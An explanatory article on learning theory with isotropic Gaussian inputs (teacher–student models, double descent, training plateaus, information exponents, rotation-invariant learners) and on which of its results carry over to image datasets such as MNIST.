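# Isotropic Gaussian data in learning theory and what carries over to image data such as MNIST

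## Gaussian inputs, image benchmarks and the question of transfer

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to examples performs on new ones. To calculate that performance exactly, a theorist has to specify the probability distribution the examples come from. Much of the field assumes that each input is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Theorists call the distribution of these inputs the isotropic Gaussian and write it N(0, I_d). Practitioners train on photographs, scanned text and sound recordings, none of which resembles a list of independent random numbers. Researchers usually check whether results for Gaussian inputs also hold for such data by testing them on small image collections, above all the MNIST database of handwritten digits.

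"Isotropic" means the same in every direction. The density of a Gaussian input x is proportional to the product of the d factors exp(−xᵢ²/2), which equals exp(−‖x‖²/2) and so depends only on the length ‖x‖. Rotating the inputs therefore leaves their distribution unchanged, and only the labels can distinguish one direction from another.

### Gaussian inputs and images in 784 dimensions

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a vector of 784 numbers. The squared length of a standard Gaussian input of the same dimension is the sum of 784 squared standard normals. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 784 and variance 1,568, or a standard deviation of about 40. The length is therefore about 28, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all Gaussian inputs lie in a thin shell at about that distance from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin.

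The angle between two independent inputs is just as predictable. Its cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√784 = 1/28, so the angle is typically within about two degrees of a right angle. Any two inputs are therefore roughly 40 apart, and an input's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest. In digit images, by contrast, pixel brightness is never negative, so two raw images that share any ink have a positive cosine. Two upright 1s almost coincide, while a 1 and a wide 0 barely overlap.

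MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale, and the task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9. Its makers remixed older samples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, written by census employees and high-school students. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) kept the image size and the split but replaced the digits with fashion products in ten categories, so that any program written for MNIST would run on it unchanged. CIFAR-10, which is harder, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has three colour values, so d is 3,072.

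The covariance matrix Σ is the standard summary of how the data's coordinates vary together. Its entry Σᵢⱼ is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9, for the direction in which both pixels brighten together, and 0.1, for the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens. For the isotropic Gaussian, Σ is the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 1.

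### What the learners do

A learner takes n training inputs with their labels and returns a function f. Its test error is the average loss of f on fresh inputs from the same distribution. The loss is usually the squared difference between prediction and label or, in classification, the fraction of wrong answers. Sample complexity is the number n that a learner needs to bring the test error below a chosen level, and theorists mostly want to know how it grows with the input dimension d. The growth matters because a linear rule on 784 pixels has 784 unknown coefficients, whereas a general quadratic rule has a further 307,720 for the squares and products of pixels, about five times the number of training images in MNIST.

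Linear regression predicts f(x) = w·x, with the weights w chosen to minimise the sum of squared training errors. With one-dimensional inputs 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 3, the best slope is (1·2 + 2·3)/(1² + 2²) = 1.6. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖², which pulls the weights towards zero; with λ = 3, the slope falls to 8/(5 + 3) = 1. In many dimensions the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists their labels. The penalty shrinks the weights most along directions in which the inputs vary least. Given plenty of isotropic data, ridge regression therefore shrinks all directions about equally, but on images it shrinks some more than others because the pixel data vary more in some directions than in others.

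Kernel regression can fit curved functions. It predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the kernel K(x, x′) measures similarity. If K is exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the training inputs 0 and 2 have labels +1 and −1, fitting both points exactly gives weights of about +1.16 and −1.16. The prediction at x = 0.5 is then about 0.65, positive because 0.5 is closer to 0. Adding the same ridge penalty softens the fit and gives kernel ridge regression. On high-dimensional isotropic inputs, such a kernel provides little information because all the distances are nearly the same.

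A random-features model passes the input through many random units and fits only the weights on their outputs. It computes f(x) = Σ vₖ g(wₖ·x), where the weights wₖ are random and fixed, and g is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, max(0, z). For example, no straight line fits |x| on the real line, but two random units with weights 0.7 and −1.3 compute max(0, 0.7x) and max(0, −1.3x), and output weights of 1/0.7 and 1/1.3 then reproduce |x| exactly. In more dimensions, a good fit takes many more units. As the number of units grows, the model approaches kernel regression with a fixed kernel, by the law of large numbers.

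A two-layer neural network has the same formula, but training also changes the hidden weights wₖ. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example or a small batch at a time and moves every weight slightly against the gradient of the loss. Suppose a network with a single ReLU unit has w = 0.5 and v = 1, and the next example is x = 2 with label 3. The output is 1, so the error is −2. For the loss ½(f(x) − label)², the gradients are −4 for w and −2 for v, so a step with learning rate 0.1 changes w to 0.9 and v to 1.2. The output on that example rises to 2.16.

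Under some initial scalings, the hidden weights barely move during training, and a wide network then behaves as a fixed kernel method. This is called lazy training. In feature learning, the hidden weights move and adapt to the task. Much of the interest in Gaussian theory comes from its ability to separate these two cases exactly.

### Where the teacher–student setup came from

One long tradition in learning theory assumes no particular data distribution and bounds the worst case, using a measure of how well a method can fit random labels. In slides for a 2019 conference, the physicist Krzakala called this a very pessimistic scenario and contrasted it with physicists' habit of studying an idealised model of the data.

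Physicists chose the teacher–student setup, in which a fixed function, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a student tries to recover the teacher's rule from the inputs and labels. Zdeborová and Krzakala, in *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), trace it to "model B" in a 1989 paper by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida on the perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. Earlier work had mostly examined how many random labels the perceptron could store. A teacher provides a rule to learn, so one can calculate how well the student generalises. Krzakala's slides list other contributors from the same years, including Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989).

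The inputs in this early work were not always Gaussian. In 1990 Krogh and Hertz solved a linear version with N binary inputs, and found a sharp change from imperfect to perfect generalisation when the number of examples reached N. Whether the coordinates are binary or normal often makes no difference when N is large, because a hidden unit receives a weighted sum of many independent coordinates, which is close to normal either way. The calculations do require the coordinates to be independent, or nearly so, and to have equal variance.

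Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), extended the setup to two-layer networks. Their inputs have uncorrelated coordinates with zero mean and unit variance, the student trains on each example once, and a few overlaps between student and teacher weights (the "order parameters") describe the whole course of training. Training passes through a plateau, a long stretch in which the error hardly falls because all the student's hidden units imitate the teacher equally well and none has yet specialised. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019), call the version with Gaussian inputs and a random teacher network the "vanilla" teacher–student setup. They credit it to Gardner and Derrida and count it among the main tools for studying average-case generalisation.

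### The case for solvable settings, and the objection

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) offer a broad defence of such models in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They point out that physicists learned a good deal about complicated systems from the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve. A solvable model of learning can likewise reveal a mechanism to look for in realistic networks. They add that any complete theory would have to cover the simple cases too.

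Their best example is the deep linear network, a stack of layers without nonlinear functions. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved its training exactly for isotropic inputs and a suitable starting point, and found that the network learns the strongest relations between input and output first. Other groups later observed that ordinary nonlinear networks learn simple functions before complex ones. With Gaussian inputs, researchers can also prove that networks which learn features need fewer samples than kernel methods when the target depends on only a few directions of the input. These proofs don't establish whether the advantage is the same size on images.

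Goldt and colleagues object that approaches with independent random inputs are "by construction blind" to key structural properties of real datasets. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) starts from the fact that learning a generic function in high dimension takes an impossible number of samples. Deep networks do learn from images, so images and their labels must have a great deal of structure. If that structure is why deep learning works, a theory whose inputs have none can explain at most part of the success. The paper also argues that two classical kinds of structure, smooth targets and data near a low-dimensional surface, are not enough to explain this success, because ordinary kernel methods can already exploit both and still often do much worse than deep networks.

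Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. They also concede that highly simplified data models have left a gap between prediction and practice. They therefore accept most of the objection. One can still make the more modest claim that a mechanism found in a Gaussian model may also exist elsewhere, but researchers then have to check each mechanism on non-Gaussian data.

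### How images depart from the assumption

Images break the isotropic Gaussian assumption in three ways, and a result can hold under one of them and fail under another. The most visible is unequal variance. The corners of MNIST images are blank, the pixels near the centre vary a lot, and neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so a few directions account for much of the variance. Theorists call such inputs anisotropic. Anisotropic inputs can still be Gaussian, with a covariance matrix that is not a multiple of the identity.

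Images also have higher-order statistics, which the mean and covariance do not determine. For example, a point placed at random on a circle of radius √2 has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, like two independent standard normals. But when one coordinate is large the other must be small, and the average of x₁²x₂² is ½, compared with 1 for independent normals. Strokes and edges in images produce this kind of dependence among many pixels at once. Solvable theories with such inputs are still rare. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) describes its analysis as a first step. It treats inputs generated by a branching process, keeping the exact distribution along one important direction and approximating everything else as Gaussian.

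The remaining difference is in the labels. In the vanilla setup, the teacher's weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, and isotropic inputs have no structure for them to relate to. In MNIST, a digit's label depends on its shape, and images of the same digit cluster together. Goldt and colleagues distinguish a "teacher task", in which the label is a function of the full input vector, from a "latent task", in which it depends only on the input's position on the low-dimensional surface near which the data lie. For MNIST, they cite estimates that this surface has about 14 dimensions.

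Researchers can introduce or remove these departures one at a time. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) reports an experiment that keeps the MNIST images but replaces their digit labels with labels generated by a random network. The lowest error that any method could reach stayed the same when Gaussian vectors with the same covariance replaced the images. The theory's predictions differed from the measurements at small sample sizes, which the paper attributes to a few very large eigenvalues that its formulas ignore. The higher-order statistics of the images therefore made no visible difference in this test, but it could not show whether they matter for recognising digits because the labels did not identify the digits.

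A simple Gaussian model can mispredict accuracy when the labels are tied to the data. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) uses a baseline model in which the class centres and the scatter of examples around them are both isotropic Gaussians. The model's predicted accuracy matches real representations only after one removes the correlations between the centres and the scatter.

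The Gaussian and isotropy assumptions can also play separate roles in a proof. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies linear networks trained to reproduce their own input. Its main approximation does not require Gaussian training data, because the data enter only through their sample covariance. It needs isotropy only to simplify the expression for the error on new data. A theorem stated for N(0, I_d) may therefore hold for a wider class of data.

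### Three grades of transfer

"The theory holds on MNIST" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, it means that exact error values carry over. Saad and Solla calculate that a student with three hidden units, learning from a teacher with three hidden units, has an error of 0.0203 on the plateau at small learning rates. If this value transferred exactly, the same network would plateau at an error of 0.0203 on other inputs labeled by the same kind of teacher.

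A weaker reading requires only that growth rates match. For example, the error may fall as the same power of n, or the required number of samples may grow as the same power of d, with different constants. A still weaker reading requires only qualitative agreement, such as whether a plateau appears or which method performs better, without any claim about size. Agreement on exact values over the whole range of n and d would imply the other two, but a theory can rank methods correctly without predicting any of their errors accurately.

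Growth rates in the input dimension d are awkward to test on a benchmark such as MNIST, where every image has 784 pixels. Experimenters can choose any sample size n up to 60,000, but to vary d they have to shrink or crop the images, which also changes the covariance.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) models images as an anisotropic Gaussian with their measured covariance, calls this assumption naive, and finds that the predicted errors are often close to the measured ones. This is good evidence for Gaussian calculations that use the right covariance, but it is little evidence for the isotropic formula, in which all 784 covariance eigenvalues equal 1.

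## Exact theory for isotropic inputs and what rotational symmetry rules out

A linear model or a two-layer network uses an input x only through its projections w·x on the model's weight vectors. When x is isotropic Gaussian, each projection is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance ‖w‖², and two projections w·x and v·x have covariance w·v. These variances and covariances determine the joint distribution of all the projections, so the average error depends on the weight vectors of the student and teacher only through their lengths and inner products, or overlaps. Rotating all the weight vectors together therefore leaves the average error unchanged.

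For example, in linear regression on isotropic inputs with a teacher w*, the average squared error of a student w is ‖w − w*‖² = ‖w‖² − 2w·w* + ‖w*‖², which depends only on the length of w − w*. For two neighbouring pixels whose covariance has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the error also depends on the direction of w − w*. If this difference has length 1, the error is 1.9 when it points along the first eigenvector and 0.1 when it points along the second.

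The perceptron's error rate has an equally short formula. Let θ be the angle between w and w*. The student and teacher outputs depend only on the projection of x onto the plane of w and w*, and the direction of this projection is uniformly random. The outputs differ when it falls into one of two wedges, each of angle θ, so the error rate is 2θ/2π = θ/π, or one third when θ is 60 degrees.

The reduction grows with the size of the network. On inputs of MNIST's size, a student and a teacher with three hidden units apiece have 6 × 784 = 4,704 first-layer weights in total, but only 21 lengths and overlaps.

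### Least squares and double descent

Suppose the labels are y = β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β has length r, and one fits them by least squares, that is, linear regression without a ridge penalty. When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of them. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculate the excess error of this solution, the average squared difference between its prediction and β·x on a fresh input. They work in the proportional regime, in which n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. For isotropic inputs,

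excess error = σ² d/(n − d) when n > d,

excess error = r²(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n) when n < d.

With more examples than dimensions, the error comes from noise alone. The fitted weights differ from β by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where ε lists the noise values. The average squared length of this difference is σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. If the sample covariance XᵀX/n were exactly the identity, the trace would be d/n. But in a finite sample its eigenvalues spread between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², although the true eigenvalues all equal 1. Inverting XᵀX divides by the small eigenvalues, which amplifies the noise. As n falls from 2d to 1.1d, the smallest eigenvalue falls from about 0.086 to about 0.002 and the excess error rises from σ² to 10σ². For 784 pixels, that is a drop from 1,568 examples to about 862.

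With fewer examples than dimensions, the fit also misses part of β. Without noise, the shortest exact fit is the projection of β onto the span of the n training inputs. That span is a random subspace with no preferred orientation, so the projection keeps on average a fraction n/d of β's squared length, whichever way β points. The remaining r²(1 − n/d) is the first term of the formula. The noise term follows from the same calculation as before, with n and d exchanged.

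With n fixed, the error rises to a peak at d = n as d increases, then falls. Belkin and colleagues had found this shape in neural networks and random forests in 2018 and named it double descent. The peak occurs because only one weight vector fits the training labels at d = n, and it needs very large weights to fit the noise along directions in which the sample hardly varies. When d exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the shortest one spreads the noise over more coordinates.

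The isotropic model reproduces the error peak seen in large networks, but not their tendency to predict best with far more parameters than examples, as they often do. Hastie and colleagues show that the error in this model is always lowest at some d < n. If r² is no larger than σ², the shortest exact fit always does worse than predicting zero. If r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the error in the second descent falls to 3 at d = 2n, then rises towards 4, the error from predicting zero. At d = n/2 the error is only 1. A well-chosen ridge penalty also beats the unpenalised fit at every ratio of n to d.

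When n > d, the formula holds for any invertible covariance, because stretching the inputs along some direction and shrinking the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Isotropy matters only when n < d, where the method selects short weight vectors and so depends on the scale of each direction. The inputs need not be Gaussian in either case, since independent coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four give the same limit.

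### Two-layer networks and the cause of the plateau

The weights of a two-layer network change nonlinearly, but the overlaps still suffice to describe training. The student computes f(x) = Σ vᵢ g(λᵢ) with λᵢ = wᵢ·x/√d, and the teacher has the same form with projections ρₙ = wₙ*·x/√d. The order parameters are the student's overlaps Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ/d, the student–teacher overlaps Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·wₙ*/d and the teacher's fixed overlaps Tₙₘ. Online training uses each example once. Each step changes wᵢ by −(η/√d) vᵢ g′(λᵢ) e x, where η is the learning rate and e is the prediction minus the label.

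Taking the inner product of this step with wₙ* and dividing by d gives the change in Rᵢₙ, which is −(η/d) vᵢ g′(λᵢ) e ρₙ. A single example thus moves the overlap by only about 1/d. Many examples pass before it changes noticeably, and by then their random effects have nearly averaged out. Measuring time t as the number of examples divided by d, one obtains

dRᵢₙ/dt = −η vᵢ ⟨g′(λᵢ) e ρₙ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dt = −η vᵢ ⟨g′(λᵢ) e λₖ⟩ − η vₖ ⟨g′(λₖ) e λᵢ⟩ + η² vᵢvₖ ⟨g′(λᵢ) g′(λₖ) e²⟩,

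where the angle brackets denote averages over inputs. The last term contains the squared length of x divided by d, which is close to 1 for nearly every Gaussian input. If the second layer trains too, a similar equation describes vᵢ.

Everything inside the brackets is a function of the projections (and of any label noise), and the covariances of the projections are Q, R and T. The equations therefore close, meaning that the current overlaps are enough to determine how the overlaps change. *Align, then memorise* (2020) reduces the averages that involve the weights of one unit to three-dimensional Gaussian integrals, which have explicit solutions when g is linear or the S-shaped function erf(z/√2). For that S-shaped g, the average product of two units' outputs is (2/π) arcsin[C₁₂/√((1 + C₁₁)(1 + C₂₂))], where C is the covariance of their projections. If the student and teacher each have one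 unit and Q = T = 1, the error, defined as half the mean squared difference between their outputs, is 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2). This is 1/3 at R = 0, about 0.17 at R = 0.5 and zero at R = 1.

Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, describe the solution as exact in the limit of large input dimension. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) later proved this in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. They showed that over any fixed span of t, the order parameters of a real training run differ from the solution on average by at most a constant divided by √d. Their theorem assumes N(0, I_d) inputs, a smooth bounded g and a fixed number of hidden units. In simulations with d = 784 and a four-unit teacher, single training runs followed the predicted error curves closely.

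Isotropic inputs require fewer order parameters. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the error depends on wᵢᵀΣwₙ*. The rate of change of this overlap involves the same overlap with Σ² in place of Σ, whose rate of change involves Σ³, and so on. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, close this chain of equations by using one set of overlaps for each distinct eigenvalue of Σ. The isotropic Gaussian has a single distinct eigenvalue, so it needs only one set.

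The plateau arises because the student's hidden units are interchangeable. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates on every example, so they stay identical. Random initial weights put the student close to such a state, since its overlaps with the teacher are all near zero and differ only by about 1/√d. Training first moves all the units towards the same combination of the teacher's weight vectors, and the error falls until no shared weight vector can reduce it further.

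The arcsine formula gives the height of the plateau. Take three teacher units with perpendicular weight vectors and T = 1, and three student units that all share one weight vector. By symmetry the best shared vector has the same overlap R with each teacher unit, so Q = 3R², and the error is

(1/π) [9 arcsin(Q/(1 + Q)) + π/2 − 18 arcsin(R/√(2(1 + Q)))].

Its minimum is at Q = 0.2 and R ≈ 0.258, where both arcsines equal 0.1674. The error there is (π/2 − 9 × 0.1674)/π ≈ 0.0203, which is Saad and Solla's plateau value.

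This symmetric state is an unstable fixed point of the equations. Small differences between the units grow exponentially, and the plateau ends when they become large enough for each student unit to specialise in one teacher unit. A difference that starts at δ and grows as δeᶜᵗ takes a time of about ln(1/δ)/c to become large. With δ near 1/√d, this time is about ln(d)/(2c). One unit of time is d examples, so the escape takes on the order of d log d examples. These calculations show that plateaus must occur for isotropic inputs, but experiments are needed to find out whether they occur on digit images.

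The equations also cover students with more hidden units than their teacher. Suppose the teacher has M hidden units, the student has M + L, the second layer is fixed and the labels carry noise of variance σ². For S-shaped units and a small learning rate η, Goldt and colleagues find a final error of about (σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3), which grows with L because the surplus units pick up noise. With a four-unit teacher, doubling the student from four to eight units multiplies the final error by about 2.7. If both layers are trained on the same kind of data, the final error of these networks instead stays constant or falls as the student grows.

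### Single-index targets and the information exponent

A single-index target y = φ(θ*·x) depends on the input through only one projection, where θ* is an unknown unit vector and φ is the link function. Let the student be φ(θ·x), with the same φ and a learned unit vector θ. For a given φ, the error then depends only on the overlap m = θ·θ*.

Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the standard normal distribution, make this dependence explicit. Scaled to have mean square 1, they begin with h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6. Any link function φ with a finite mean square is a sum Σ cₖhₖ(z), where cₖ is the average of φ(z)hₖ(z). For example, z³ = 3h₁ + √6h₃.

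The calculation rests on one property. If z and z′ are standard normals with correlation m, the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z′) is mᵏ when j = k and zero otherwise. For k = 2 one can check this directly. The average of z²z′² is 1 + 2m², so the average of h₂(z)h₂(z′) is (1 + 2m² − 1)/2 = m². Since θ·x and θ*·x are two such normals, the correlation loss 1 − f(x)y has the average

1 − Σ cₖ²mᵏ.

The loss depends on the d unknown weights only through m, and it is a power series in m. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) gives essentially the same series for the squared loss, whose average is 2Σ cₖ²(1 − mᵏ) plus a constant for noise.

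The information exponent, k, is the degree of the first non-constant term in the Hermite expansion. The ReLU and z³ both have exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2. Removing the linear part of z³ leaves z³ − 3z, whose exponent is 3. The exponent matters because a random starting vector has an overlap m with θ* of only about 1/√d, or 1/28 for 784 pixels, and the slope of the loss there is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. For exponent 1 the slope does not shrink with m, whereas for exponent 3 it is proportional to m², which is about 1/784.

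The required number of examples depends on how this slope compares with the noise in the gradients. With step size δ/d, the useful part of each step raises m by about (δ/d)mᵏ⁻¹, ignoring constants. For k = 1, the overlap grows steadily and reaches a fixed size after about d/δ steps. For k = 2, it grows exponentially, which adds a factor of log d. For k ≥ 3, most of the steps are taken while the overlap is still near its starting value. The total is about (d/δ) × (1/m)ᵏ⁻² with m at that value, or dᵏᐟ²/δ.

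A larger δ would shorten the wait, but each step also moves m at random by about δ/d. Over T steps these random movements add up to about δ√T/d, which must not exceed the starting overlap of 1/√d, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Substituting this δ into T = dᵏᐟ²/δ gives T = dᵏ⁻¹. Online training uses a fresh example at each step, so it needs about d examples for exponent 1, d log d for exponent 2 and dᵏ⁻¹ for larger exponents. Ben Arous and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors, for starts with a positive overlap.

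At d = 784 and exponent 3, the count is about d² = 614,656, roughly ten times the size of MNIST's training set. The constants in the theorem could change this number considerably, but raising the exponent to 4 would increase it to about 480 million.

For exponents of 2 or more, almost all the data goes into finding a first noticeable overlap. Once m has reached a fixed size, finishing takes a number of examples proportional to d, whatever the exponent. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the link z³ − 3z, runs from random starts used most of their 90 million examples to find that overlap, while runs that started at m = 0.5 converged rapidly when given 1.5 million.

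### How reused data and transformed labels lower the count

The count of dᵏ⁻¹ applies to one algorithm, online gradient descent with the squared or correlation loss. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) keeps the correlation loss but adds random noise to the descent and averages the weights over the whole run. The individual weight vectors' overlap with θ* stays near its starting value of 1/√d throughout, but for odd exponents their average points towards θ*. For even exponents, the method averages products of the weights instead. Followed by ordinary online training, this method needs about dᵏᐟ² examples. For exponent 3 and d = 784 that is 784^1.5 = 21,952, which is fewer than the number of images in MNIST.

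Transforming the labels can help even more. For example, if y = z³ − 3z with z = θ*·x, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so the labels have no linear correlation with the hidden direction. But the cubed labels do, because the average of y³z is the average of z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴, which is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. The cubed labels therefore have information exponent 1, and about d examples suffice instead of d².

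The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. An even link can't have exponent 1 because z and −z produce the same label, so no function of the label can recover the sign. The exponent can be higher for non-polynomial functions. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites z²exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4.

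| Link function | Information exponent | Online gradient descent | Count at d = 784 | Generative exponent | Rate with the best efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | d | 784 | 1 | d |
| z² − 1 | 2 | d log d | about 5,200 | 2 | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 614,656 | 1 | d |
| z²exp(−z²) | 4 | d³ | about 480 million | 4 | d² |

The rates omit constants, and the last column also omits logarithmic factors.

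Training can transform the labels without a separate preprocessing step. When gradient descent reuses an example, the earlier step has already shifted w·x by an amount proportional to y‖x‖²/d, and hence to y. The new gradient is y times a nonlinear function of this shifted projection, so it contains terms in y², y³ and so on. The choice of loss function can also transform the labels. When predictions are near zero, the gradient multiplies each input by a multiple of y under squared loss, but by the sign of y under absolute error.

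Results from 2025 and 2026 have largely settled how far this goes for isotropic inputs. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the exponent to multi-index targets, which depend on a few projections of the input. It shows that about dˢᐟ² samples (or d, if that is larger) are sufficient, where s is the extended exponent, and that this many are necessary for the broad class of algorithms that low-degree polynomials of the data can express. The paper uses a specialised spectral algorithm to reach this rate. Chen and colleagues reach the same rate for single-index targets by training a two-layer network with a modified gradient method. In their experiments on z²exp(−z²), the required sample size grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts.

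In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a training method closer to ordinary practice. They train the two layers of a network one after the other by gradient descent and prove that it learns a wide class of multi-index polynomials from nearly d examples. Training of the first layer has to continue long enough to remove noise from the weights, but stop before all the units align with the strongest directions and miss the others. The proof also requires that the loss expose every hidden direction at once, which excludes targets that a learner can discover only in stages.

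The table's large counts therefore reflect online training with a particular loss more than they reflect Gaussian data. MNIST users normally go through the training set many times, so the figure of 614,656 would not apply to them even if digit labels followed a link of exponent 3. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) add in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that high generative exponents usually require finely tuned functions, and that a small change to the target often removes the difficulty.

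They find that label noise is a more robust obstacle. For even link functions with no h₂ term, such as h₄, the best known efficient methods typically need a number of examples that grows as d divided by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. A method with unlimited computing time needs only about d divided by the ratio. At a ratio of 0.01, these are roughly 10,000d and 100d examples, again ignoring constants.

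Isotropic inputs remain the standard assumption in late 2026. Defilippis and colleagues adopt them for simplicity and expect, but do not prove, that their results extend to a much larger class of distributions. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) also uses N(0, I_d) inputs to study networks whose width grows in proportion to d. In these networks the number of overlaps grows without limit, so the equations of Saad and Solla no longer give a short description.

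The Hermite expansion still makes the calculation tractable before specialisation, when the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher and a few averages over the overlaps describe its progress. Individual units begin to specialise after about kʳ/(log k)ʳ⁻² examples, where k is now the width and r is the first degree above 2 at which the activation function has a non-zero Hermite coefficient. For an S-shaped activation r is 3, and for the ReLU it is 4. Zhou and colleagues have no comparably short general description of learning after specialisation.

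### What a rotation-invariant learner cannot exploit

Rotational symmetry also limits some learners, including on images. Suppose we replace every image x with Ux in both training and testing, where U is a fixed 784 × 784 rotation matrix. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the result generally looks like noise rather than a picture turned on its side. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is a milder version of this operation, and the argument below covers it too.

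A dense network, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel, learns as well from the rotated images as from the originals. Its first layer depends on w·x, and replacing w by Uw undoes the rotation, since (Uw)·(Ux) = w·x. The gradient for w is a multiple of x, so the gradient for Uw is the same multiple of Ux. A run on rotated images that starts from rotated weights therefore makes the same predictions at every step as the original run. Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution after a rotation, so the rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) show in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that this holds for dense networks of any depth and width, with or without momentum and a ridge-type penalty.

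This argument doesn't assume Gaussian data, so a dense network reaches the same accuracy on MNIST, on average over initial weights, when the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. The network's only information about which pixels are neighbours comes from the training data. A convolutional network has this information built in, because it applies the same small filter at every position.

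A small example shows how rotation invariance can increase the number of training examples a learner needs. Each input has d coordinates, only one of which is non-zero. That coordinate is +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. A rotation-invariant learner's prediction on a new input can depend only on that input's inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the test inputs are perpendicular to all of the training inputs. Their inner products are all zero and give no information about the label, so the learner is wrong on half of these inputs and its overall error rate is at least 25%. For d = 784, this bound holds for any sample smaller than 392. Yet the sum of the coordinates gives the right label for every input, and a learner restricted to rules that treat all coordinates alike could find this rule from a single example.

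Andrew Ng showed a gap of this kind in 2004 by comparing rotation-invariant learners with logistic regression under a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which favours rules that use few coordinates. On some tasks the rotation-invariant learners needed more examples by a factor proportional to d.

Li and colleagues prove a larger gap for a single task on N(0, I_d) inputs. The label indicates whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Every rotation-invariant learner needs a number of examples proportional to d² to get below some fixed error rate, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

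This proof depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Their distribution is the same after any rotation, so all the information about which coordinates matter has to come from the labels. A rotation-invariant learner that can solve the task can also solve every rotated copy of it. The number of distinguishable copies grows exponentially in d², because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles. Each label provides at most one bit, so identifying the right copy takes on the order of d² labels. In images, unequal variances and correlations between pixels distinguish some directions from others, and a dense network can use this information. The lower bound therefore doesn't automatically apply to images, even though the learner is still rotation-invariant.

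A version for regression has explicit constants. The targets are weighted sums of squared coordinates, Σ αᵢxᵢ². To bring the squared error below a fraction ε of the labels' mean square for every choice of weights αᵢ, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least (1 − ε)d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples. A suitable convolutional network needs at most d. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are about 277,650 and 784. With 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set, the rotation-invariant learner would still have a squared error of about 80% of the mean square on some of these targets.

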